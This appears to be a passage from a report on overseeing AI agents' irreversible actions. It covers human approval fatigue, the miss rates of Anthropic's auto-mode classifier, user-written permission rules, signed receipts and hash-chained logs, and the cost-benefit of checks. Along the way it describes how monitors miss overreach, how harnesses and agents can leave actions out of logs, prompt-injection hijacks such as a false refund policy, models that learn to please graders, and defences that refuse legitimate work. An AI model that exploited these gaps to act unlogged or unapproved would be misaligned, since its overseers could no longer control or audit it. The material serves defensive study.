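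Anthropic hired a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

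Anthropic gives the two totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company already used the classifier, adding these testers as second approvers would have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Together, the classifier and the testers would still have missed 110 commands.

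By the formula, both would have missed about 100 if their misses had been independent, so the correlation was only about 0.09. The testers added little mainly because they missed so many. The overlap made this somewhat worse, since the testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this decline approval fatigue. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

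Anthropic makes Claude Code and ran the study through its vendor, and the result supports a change Anthropic wanted to make. The testers were also not working on their own code, and an engineer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large. The study is good evidence that people who approve a stream of mostly harmless commands will miss most of the dangerous ones, but much weaker evidence about an expert who gets one request a week.

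Usage figures also suggest that people stop reading permission prompts. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of these prompts, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Plans may be easier to judge because each describes a whole task in ordinary language and users see far fewer plans than commands. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, and most single commands are harmless, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger.

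Fatigue also leads people to remove the approval step. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the sample included only flagged sessions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system.

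### Rules that users write in advance

If people approve too much when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. The user's instructions required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading the user's private messages.

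One group of users had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked |
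|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| An AI model, with referrals to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that had to approve each action and 14.5 points below the AI group's, though the latter difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete nearly all the required actions.

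Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules rarely decided whether an action ran. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, users had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without affecting any required one, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was understandable, because they couldn't know what would come up that day.

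In the AI model's group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, but users approved almost half of them. The prompts described each action without saying that it went beyond the task. An approver that detects a problem should therefore refuse the action or explain the problem to the user, rather than only ask for approval.

Not all of these approvals were clearly mistakes. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, most participants in every group agreed, and many travellers would be glad of the call. Yan counts it as overreach because nobody had asked for it. But participants also approved things they had previously rejected. In the group with its own rules, participants were prompted 56 times about an action after answering "never" to a matching example, and they approved it 24 times.

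The day was simulated, so no real money or data was at risk. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, although the original random sample gave a similar result. The experiment doesn't show why that group approved more, but people who have written a rule may feel that they have already been careful. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a company can't judge an approval system by asking its users whether they feel in control.

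### AI approvers

An AI approver doesn't get tired, but an agent might talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how its approver, a classifier, avoids this. The system gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and all tool output. The agent therefore can't argue that a deletion is safe, and malicious text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. When the developers included the removed material, the classifier did worse on a test of real overreaching actions.

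The classifier works in two stages. A quick check, which leans towards blocking, either passes the action or flags it. If it flags the action, the model reasons about it at more length and may clear it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, the full process missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone.

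In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of the code. As proposed in the discussion of authority, an irreversible action should require an instruction that names the operation.

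A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the task, and the system turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This limits the disruption from false refusals, but it also gives a determined agent several attempts. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43%. This figure is only an illustration, because in practice the attempts would be similar and the classifier's verdicts would be correlated.

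There is some direct evidence that an AI approver helps against hijacking. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the approver switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool show an approver's effect more clearly. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about two-thirds.

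The classifier Anthropic describes is a Claude model, like the agents it supervises. If both learned to treat a storage volume with "old" in its name as safe to delete, the agent will propose the deletion and the classifier will approve it. In that case, the classifier's miss rate on dangerous commands in general understates how often it misses this agent's errors, which is the rate the company needs to know.

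Anthropic's figures are consistent with this worry. The classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data, 11% of the commands in the experiment with testers, and 17% of the real overreaching actions, which Claude had chosen. But the three sets contain different kinds of action, the last has only 52 cases, and the classifier changed between tests, so the rates don't establish that the two models share blind spots.

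A model from another company may miss different errors, although companies train their models on much of the same public text. Using a different model also doesn't help when both approvers rely on the same faulty source, such as an inaccurate log. To measure the overlap, a company can plant errors that resemble its agent's real ones and count how many both approvers miss, as in the table of Anthropic's results.

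Better evidence can help more than another approver. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier by inserting artificial dangerous actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public or contained unsaved work, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

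### What the approver of volume 17 should see

An AI approver that saw only the operator's order and the agent's request would probably approve the deletion of volume 17. The order names the operation, and the volume meets the 90-day condition. A tired human with the same two pieces of information would do no better. To catch the mistake about the accounts, the approver needs evidence from outside the agent:

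| Evidence | Source | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact request | The provider's deletion service | The agent has requested volume 71 |
| The operator's order, word for word | The signed order | The operator asked for lower costs, not a deletion |
| The volume's owner and a list of its files | The provider's records and a read-only tool | The volume holds last year's accounts |
| The location of the backups and the date of the last test restore | The backup service | The only backup is on the same volume |
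| The other ways to save the money | The provider | Archiving the volume would be enough |

File names are a risk if the approver is an AI model, because anyone who could write to the volume could have put an instruction in one. The read-only tool could report only the files' types, ages and sizes, and a human could review the names.

The approver should see the agent's stated reason last, if at all. They should first answer a question that requires looking at the evidence, such as "What is on this volume, and who will need it?" A button marked "Approve" encourages the habit that Anthropic measured. The company can also occasionally send plainly wrong test requests, with the deletion disabled, to see how many the approver accepts.

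The choice of approver matters as much as the screen. A colleague who knows about storage may share the operator's idea of which volumes are useless, while someone in finance will recognise the accounts even if they know nothing about storage. The provider's records should therefore name an owner for each volume, and the gate should send the request to that person. If no owner is named, the gate should hold the request until someone has opened volume 17 and checked its contents.

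## Receipts and what they prove

Even a careful approver can miss something. If the auditors ask for last year's accounts six months after the provider deletes volume 17, the finance department will want to know who ordered the deletion, who approved it and on what evidence. The volume will be gone, so the answers will have to come from records.

Receipts are signed records for this purpose. They are also tamper-evident, which means that a change to the record will show, not that nobody can make one. People use receipts to support four different claims, and each claim needs its own evidence:

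| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example for volume 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made a decision | An entry signed by whoever decided | The gate's signed approval |
| The decision followed a named rule | The rule's text and version, and the facts or proof that satisfied it | The 90-day rule and the provider's data on idle time |
| The action happened | A record from the system that carried it out | The storage service's record of the deletion |
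| Nothing is missing from the record | A second record of every such action, kept by someone else | The provider's own list of that month's deletions |

### Signatures, chains and public logs

The gate computes a digital signature from the entry and a private key that only the gate holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but the text may still be false.

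Separate signatures don't reveal whether someone has removed an entry. A hash chain partly solves this by computing each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, entry *i*)

H is the hash function, and the first entry uses an agreed starting value. Here is a chain for volume 17, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

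| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, the operator orders the deletion of volume 17 | 4c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, the gate allows the deletion of volume 17 | a97b |
| 3 | 10:03, the storage service deletes volume 17 | 05d2 |

Suppose the operator later edits entry 1 to make it look as if the finance department gave the order. The hash of the new text is e3f0, which doesn't match 4c1e, so anyone who checks the chain will detect the change. An operator who controls the whole log could recompute all three hashes, but then the chain would no longer end in 05d2. This exposes the change only if someone outside the operator's control has kept a copy of 05d2. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) states the same condition for the log of a gate that checks agents' tool calls.

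If the agent also deleted volume 71 at 10:02 but the logging program never wrote an entry for it, all three hashes would still be correct and the chain would still end in 05d2. Neither the chain nor an outside copy of its last hash would show that an entry is missing.

Removing an entry from the chain is harder to hide. Without entry 2, the hash of entry 3 no longer fits. But if someone removes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, and only a person who has kept 05d2 will notice.

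A public append-only log lets outsiders check one entry without reading all the others. The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a receipt is among 100,000 entries, the log supplies about 17 hashes, which anyone can combine with the receipt to recompute the root. Independent witnesses sign each new root, which makes it hard for the log's operator to rewrite old entries unnoticed.

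These checks cover only the receipts that the log returns. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that if a log operator returns only 10 of 20 existing receipts, those 10 will still pass every check. To look for missing receipts, the person asking could download and search the whole log, or query several independent logs that hold the same receipts.

### Storing the record before the action

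A system can also lose an entry by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the hash chain is valid but shorter, and the refund has no record.

The remedy is to require a record before the agent can act. In the system Shaw tested, the gate stores its decision in a database before it answers the agent's software. If it can't store the decision, it returns an error, and the software either refuses the call or runs it and notes that it ran without a decision. Running the call is the default, so a company has to choose refusal for irreversible actions.

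Shaw sent the system about 156,000 requests while crashing, freezing or slowing its parts in 13 ways. The gate returned 125,112 decisions, and every one was in the log exactly once. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database reported entries as stored before they reached the disk. Five crashes under that setting lost seven decisions the gate had already returned, but the hash chain was still valid each time. Shaw ran each kind of fault only five times, on one laptop, so the test could have missed rare failures.

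The log also held 287 decisions that never reached the requester and another 4,548 that arrived after the standard software's two-second timeout. With the strict setting, those calls would not have run, even if the gate had logged them as allowed. An entry written before the action is therefore evidence of the decision but not evidence that the action happened.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes signed receipts that show whether the record had reached the disk when the gate answered. Making the gate wait for the disk raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. The slowdown matters to a busy service that records every call, but not to a company that deletes a few volumes a day.

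### Logging the proof

A stored decision is more useful if an auditor can see what justified it. In Vaughan, Jia and colleagues' *Evidence-based Audit* (2008), the log keeps the proof that permitted each access. The design puts a small trusted program, the kernel, around a resource such as a file system. When an application wants to do something, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It receives the request and a proof, in a logic like Appel and Felten's, that the rules allow it.
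2. It adds the proof to the log.
3. It carries out the operation.
4. It signs a statement that the operation took place, with its input and output.
5. It adds the statement to the log and gives the application a copy as a receipt.

The proof in the log is evidence that the decision followed a rule, and the signed statement is evidence that the action happened. An auditor can recheck the proof without trusting the application that found it.

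The proof also shows which rules led to a bad decision. For volume 17, it would contain the company's statement that the operator controls the deletion of volumes 1 to 100. An auditor investigating the lost accounts could see that this statement made no exception for financial records, and the company could add one. If the log held only the agent's explanation, the hash chain could show whether the explanation had been altered, but not whether it was true.

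Vaughan and colleagues were still building their system and reported no tests of it in use. They expected practical problems with proof size, expiring signatures, and information too sensitive to log.

### Who writes the record?

Most agents' records come from the harness, the program that runs the agent. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write 28 false records, half missing a reply and half containing an invented sentence, and the hash chain was valid for all 28.

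Records can also be wrong even if no one tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those containing several tool calls. It recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, which left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one company's model.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. The AI reader that was best at telling altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

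The researchers then kept a second record outside the harness, covering its messages to and from the model and the programs it ran. A program compared the two records in both directions. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the unaltered records. The method still requires whoever keeps the second record to be honest, unless another party has a copy. Here, the model's provider had one, and all 708 model calls matched.

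Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should write the receipt. The agent calls the service with a token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and posts it to a public log. The owner can later collect the receipts without relying on the agent or the company that runs it.

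| Who signs the receipt | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or its harness | What the agent reported doing | Whether the report is true or complete |
| The gate | What the gate allowed or refused, and under which rule | Whether the action ran, or whether the agent bypassed the gate |
| The receiving service | Which request arrived and how the service responded | Why the agent sent it, or what the agent did elsewhere |

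Receipts from the receiving service are the best evidence that an action happened, but the service's provider may have a reason to falsify them. If a fault in the provider's software deletes volume 71 when the agent asked to delete volume 17, the provider writes the receipt and could also be liable for the error. The company should therefore also keep the gate's record of the request, so that it can compare accounts from two parties with different reasons to lie.

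Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of extra computing time per call, using a simulated log on one computer. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue these receipts. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the system in 2026.

### When is a log complete?

Companies sometimes describe their logs as "complete and tamper-proof". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets two conditions for checking this description:

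- To check for tampering, an auditor compares the signatures and the hash chain with keys and a recent hash held by another party.
- To check for completeness, the auditor compares the log with a record that the agent doesn't write, and that covers every action of the relevant kind.

"Tamper-proof" is too strong a term even for a log that passes both checks, because the first check can only detect tampering, not prevent it. The second check can't detect actions missing from both records.

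In Zhao's invented example, a company requires a person's approval each time its agent emails an attachment outside the firm. The agent's signed log lists three such emails for March and passes every check, but the mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which without another record, such as one identifying the program that sent the email.

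An auditor needs a second record because the log alone can't show whether any actions were left out. Suppose the agent sent only three emails in March, all approved, and logged them. If it had also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log, the log would be identical, including its signatures and hashes. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. If that verdict is that the company followed its policy, it is wrong in the second case.

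Disproving the company's claim takes much less evidence. If the mail gateway shows that the agent sent one such email, and a complete record of approvals contains no approval for that email, the claim is false even if other records are missing. Zhao proves these results for a simplified model in which the outside records are accurate, but hasn't tested the method on real companies.

### Proving which program ran

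A signed receipt doesn't prove that the gate or the model worked as intended. Beshane notes that a signature shows only that a trusted key signed a statement, and that other tools are needed to prove that a model or a policy ran correctly. There are two main tools for this.

Remote attestation lets someone check what software a computer elsewhere is running. The computer's processor holds a private key that the software can't read. When a program loads, the processor computes the program's hash. The person checking sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The person then compares the hash with that of the program they expect, and has to trust the maker of the processor.

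A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The secret might be a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company first publishes a commitment to the weights, a code that fixes them without disclosing them. It can then prove this statement:

there are weights *w* that match the published commitment, and the model with weights *w* gives output *y* for input *x*

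Anyone can check the proof without seeing *w*, but for a large model, producing it takes far more computing than running the model.

Neither method shows that the output was right. If a faulty log led the model to output that nobody needed volume 17, a perfect proof would confirm only that this model produced that output from that log. The methods are more useful for the gate, because it is a small program that people can examine and decide whether to trust. Attestation can then confirm that the provider is running that program and not an altered copy.

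### After an irreversible loss

Receipts can help the company find out who caused the loss, claim compensation and prevent another loss, though they can't restore last year's accounts. If they show that the agent requested volume 17 and the operator had ordered the deletion, the company can rule out a hijacked agent and look at how it gives people control over volumes.

A log achieves none of this until someone acts on it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that accountability needs a body that can question whoever is responsible, judge the answer and require a remedy. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of agents' actions were clearly visible in 37, but only two clearly described a way to recover from a bad action, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge one. The difference is large, although the sample wasn't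 random and companies may have procedures they don't publish.

Receipts may also deter people from causing losses by making them more likely to have to pay. Suppose a wrong deletion costs a customer $100,000, and customers can prove who was responsible one time in ten. The operator can then expect to pay $10,000 per wrong deletion. If receipts raise the proportion to nine in ten, the expected payment rises to $90,000, and the operator has more to gain from better checks. Because weak evidence lowers its expected payments, the operator also has a reason to keep poor records, which is another argument for having the receiving service write them.

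Deterrence in this sense doesn't apply to the agent, because it pays no damages. A developer could use receipts to train the next version, but that wouldn't deter the current one. Such training might also discourage only the bad actions that leave a receipt, since the models that Højmark and colleagues studied learned to please the grader. A company could tell its agent that everything is logged, but a similar warning had no reliable effect on models' reasoning in Gema and colleagues' experiments. Responsibility has to rest with the people and companies that build, run and instruct the agent.

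### The EU's logging rule and the cost to privacy

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Shaw notes that the companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The July amendments postponed both this logging rule and the Act's two-person rule until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the logging rule will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

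An agent that tidies cloud storage will usually fall outside the rule, because what counts as high-risk depends on the use or the product. Where the rule applies, it requires less than the receipts described here provide. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The six-month minimum could also run out just as the auditors start asking about the accounts.

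Detailed records can reduce privacy, because an agent's log can contain private messages, customers' names and a minute-by-minute account of an employee's work. EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the amended AI Act, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A company can't justify keeping all its records indefinitely just by calling them an audit log.

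Storing hashes in place of the data can reduce the problem, but Beshane warns that a hash doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. Anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Even when receipts are encrypted, outsiders can see which service signed each receipt in Figuera's public log and which receipts belong to the same token.

A hash chain can also conflict with a person's right to have their data erased, since deleting an entry breaks the chain. Kodathala's gate encrypts the personal details and can erase them while keeping the rest of the entry, so the chain stays valid. The erased details are no longer available as evidence.

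A receipt for volume 17 can avoid much of this by leaving out personal data. It needs the volume's number, the signed order, the rule and its version, the approver's role, the time, and the provider's figure for how long the volume had been idle. It doesn't need the files' names or contents. If the company later has to identify the approver, it can look up who held that role in a separate record that fewer people can read.

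## What checking costs and when it pays

The argument's fifth premise is that the harm a gate prevents outweighs the gate's drawbacks. A gate can delay actions or wrongly refuse them, and somebody has to set it up and maintain it. Asking the finance department about volume 17 could save last year's accounts, but asking about every idle volume would mostly interrupt people over volumes that hold nothing of value.

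### What a delay figure includes

Published delays range from a tenth of a millisecond to several seconds, but researchers time different parts of the process. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) shows the effect most clearly. In its experiment, an approval service signs a pass for one exact action, and a gate checks the pass just before the action runs. When the service had signed the passes in advance, 95% of the final checks took no more than about 10 or 11 milliseconds. When it signed them on demand, the equivalent figure was 25 to 334 milliseconds, depending on how many requests ran at once.

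However, the prepared actions took 1.6 to 4.3 seconds on average from the start of preparation to the confirmed result, compared with 0.05 to 0.48 seconds on demand. They were slower because each pass had to wait for the rest of its batch. Early approval saves time only if the action would have had to wait anyway, as when a company finishes a report before its release date.

*StepGuard* (2026), *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) and *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) measure how long language models take to review an agent's steps. The table lists their figures alongside those for designs from earlier sections.

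| Check | Delay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-Chain Authorization | 0.1 ms (median) | The gate's decision, once it has trusted records of the request and the delegation |
| Commit-time authorization | 0.17–0.63 ms | Only the extra time compared with a simpler authorisation check; the whole process took 47–57 ms |
| Open Agent Passport | 53 ms (median) | Processing on the server, without the network trip there and back |
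| Llama Guard, as timed in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 s | A bare verdict of safe or unsafe |
| *StepGuard* | 0.60 s | A model's review of one tool call |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | A verdict with a reason and, if necessary, a question for the user |
| *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | 5.10 s (average) | The review, plus any time the agent spends revising its plan |
| Proof search in Necula and Lee's experiment | 5–10 s | Finding a proof for a short program without loops, on 1990s hardware |

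The 0.1 milliseconds don't include producing trustworthy records, which is probably the hard part. In the Open Agent Passport, applying the policy takes only about 15 of the 53 milliseconds, and looking up the passport and signing the decision take most of the rest. When Uchibeke ran the check locally, without a network, the median rose to 174 milliseconds because each check had to start a separate Python program. A tool call often takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds, so few users would notice the delay from any of the fixed-rule checks.

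Reviews by a model slow the agent more noticeably. In the *SAFETY SENTRY* test, each of the agent's steps took 3.75 seconds without review and about 42% longer with it. The total delay depends on the number of reviews as well as their speed. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that consulted a model 7.8 times per programming task on average and lengthened the task from 60 to 108 seconds. A competing system consulted its model 63.7 times per task and added 356% to the running time.

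Ciliberto and colleagues have not timed proof search for agents' tool calls. Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output need so much computing that they suit occasional audits better than checks on every call.

Human review has the least predictable delay. A reviewer at their desk may need two minutes, but a request sent on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

### The cost of setting up a check

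Somebody has to write the policies, specifications and tool models before a gate can check anything. The code can be short. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the part of the gate that evaluates justifications has 227 lines and works unchanged with different services. Connecting each of three test services took another 90 to 101 lines on top of a shared base. Working out which facts an approval for each service depends on is harder than writing the code.

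Some designs need much more of this preparation. CaMeL, a defence against hijacking, tracks where each value in a tool call came from. To test it in *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) had to write policies for their agents' actions and decide which fields in each tool's output the system should trust.

Suppose a specification costs $10,000 to write. The cost per deletion is $1.25 if the specification covers 8,000 deletions, but $200 if it covers 50. The reusable modules that Ciliberto and colleagues propose would spread the cost over many contracts. The modules would still need maintenance, because a payment provider that changes its access rules could invalidate an assumption in every contract that uses its module.

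### When a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if a harmful action runs. Without a check, the expected loss per action is *pL*. Now add a check that costs *c* per action and detects a share *d* of harmful actions. It also refuses a share *f* of acceptable actions, and each of these false refusals loses something worth *V*. The expected cost per action becomes

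p(1 − d)L + c + (1 − p)fV

The check pays if this is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

The left side is the harm prevented, and the right side is the cost of checking plus the cost of false refusals. A company should include each action's share of the set-up cost in *c*.

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, of which 8,000 are irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's sample. Eight of these (0.1%) are harmful, and each would cost $50,000. Checking each call costs $2 of a reviewer's time. The reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of acceptable calls, and each wrong refusal costs $20. The two detection rates are those of the classifier and the human testers in Anthropic's experiment.

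| | Detects 89% | Detects 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $356,000 | $54,400 |
| Reviewer's time | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| False refusals | $3,197 | $3,197 |
| Net gain | $336,803 | $35,203 |

Even the reviewer who misses most harmful calls is worth paying, because each harmful call caught saves $50,000. But neither reviewer would be worth paying to check all million calls. Reviewing them would cost $2 million and false refusals another $400,000, while even the better reviewer would still prevent only $356,000 of losses, assuming that the other 992,000 calls could do no lasting harm. If the system couldn't tell which actions are irreversible, the company would therefore do best to check nothing, so the first premise, that a system can tell, is worth $336,803 with the better reviewer.

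The answer also changes with *p* and *L*:

| Chance of harm | Loss | Net gain per call, detecting 89% | Net gain per call, detecting 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $42.10 | $4.40 |
| 0.01% | $50,000 | $2.05 | −$1.72 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $2.05 | −$1.72 |
| 0.001% | $50,000 | −$1.95 | −$2.33 |

If a harmful call causes a $50,000 loss, the better check pays for itself when more than about one call in 18,500 is harmful, and the weaker one when more than about one in 2,800 is. The third row could describe a company that adds an undo window which recovers 90% of the loss. The better check is still worth having for that company, but the weaker one is not. A company should therefore calculate how much a check would save with its other safeguards in place.

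The example probably overstates the cost of an automated reviewer. The model in *AgentBouncer* added only $0.0036 to the cost of each programming task. At that price, false refusals account for almost all the cost of checking, so whether checking is worthwhile depends on how many there are and how much each one costs. If each false refusal in the original example cost more than about $2,100, perhaps because it lost a sale, even the reviewer with the 89% detection rate would not be worth using.

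The rule can also help a company choose how strict a check should be. In Claude Code's two-stage classifier, for instance, the slower second stage cuts false refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With the example's figures for *p* and *V*, and ignoring running costs, the quick stage alone is better when a harmful action would cost more than about $15,600, and both stages together are better below that. Anthropic's choice of two stages therefore makes sense for ordinary commands, but a company might want the stricter setting for deletions that nobody can undo. (The miss rates come from only 52 actions, so the exact threshold is uncertain.)

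### Rare and very large losses

The rule is hardest to apply to disasters, because there is little evidence about *p*. Suppose a harmful call could cost $50 million, and none of the 8,000 calls so far has caused such a loss. If the calls are independent, a standard 95% upper limit for *p* is about 3/8,000, or 0.0375%, and the true figure could be close to zero. A check that detects 89% of harmful calls could therefore be worth anywhere from almost nothing to about $16,700 per call. The company has to consider how a disaster could happen, for instance whether the agent's credentials give it access to every customer's data.

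The calls may not be independent either. An attacker who hijacks the agent could make hundreds of calls harmful in one afternoon, after years in which none were.

The rule also treats one loss of $50 million as equal to 1,000 losses of $50,000. A company with $10 million in the bank might survive the small losses if they came over many years, but the large one would bankrupt it, and customers would bear whatever the company couldn't pay. On the other hand, almost any check looks worthwhile if somebody multiplies a guessed probability by a large enough loss. It is often better to reduce *L* directly, which helps whatever *p* is. For example, the agent's credentials could allow it to erase only one volume a day.

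### False refusals in security tests

Tests of defences against hijacking show how damaging false refusals can be. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that older tests failed to reveal the problem. In AgentDojo, only six of 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan in response to something it found along the way, so a defence could score well by holding the agent to its original plan. The 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* all require such changes and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a web page that tells the agent to log in first.

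The table compares their GPT-4o results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who averaged five newer models over 90 different tasks. The completion figures are for runs without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | *Beyond Instruction Override*: tasks completed | *Beyond Instruction Override*: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 95% | 17% |
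| DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan and removes suspicious text | 30% | 1% | 89% | 7% |
| Progent, which enforces rules that a model writes for each task | 7% | 2% | 75% | 15% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 13% | 1% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent starts, which doesn't work when the right steps depend on what the agent discovers. Progent did poorly at selecting which of about 33 tools to allow, and over a long task it ended up blocking nearly all the useful ones.

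A defense can lower task completion without making an agent much safer. In the newer test, Progent reduced completion by 20 percentage points but barely reduced successful attacks. The attacks changed a value in a tool call that the task needed anyway. In one case, a buyer's message cited a false policy to raise a refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, Progent blocked only eight of the 116 such harmful calls that two models made. Repeating the user's request after every tool result worked better on both measures, with 98.5% of tasks completed and 10.4% of attacks successful.

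The defences in these tests restrict the agent throughout its task, so the figures are not estimates of *f* for a gate on irreversible actions. The AgentDyn agents were also told not to ask the user for confirmation, which a real gate could do. But the tests do show how refusals add up. If a check wrongly refuses 2% of calls and any refusal ends the task, 13% of seven-call tasks fail (1 − 0.98⁷).

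Much of this loss disappears if the agent can recover. Anthropic reports that a false refusal in auto mode usually costs only one retry.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports the same relationship between false alarms and lost work for agents that act in physical settings. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. A guard with a false-alarm rate of 2.68% reduced this to 59.20%, and one with a rate of 26.76% reduced it to 45.15%.

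A low refusal rate can also mean that a gate checks very little. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) blocked only 0.11% of actions in a test of ordinary tasks, but its policies didn't cover many of the tools those tasks used.

### When waiting does the damage

So far, we have assumed that refusing or delaying an action does little harm. But during an outage, a medical emergency or an attack, waiting may itself cause an irreversible loss. If each minute of delay causes a loss of *h* and the check takes *t* minutes, the right side of the rule gains another term, (1 − p) × h × t.

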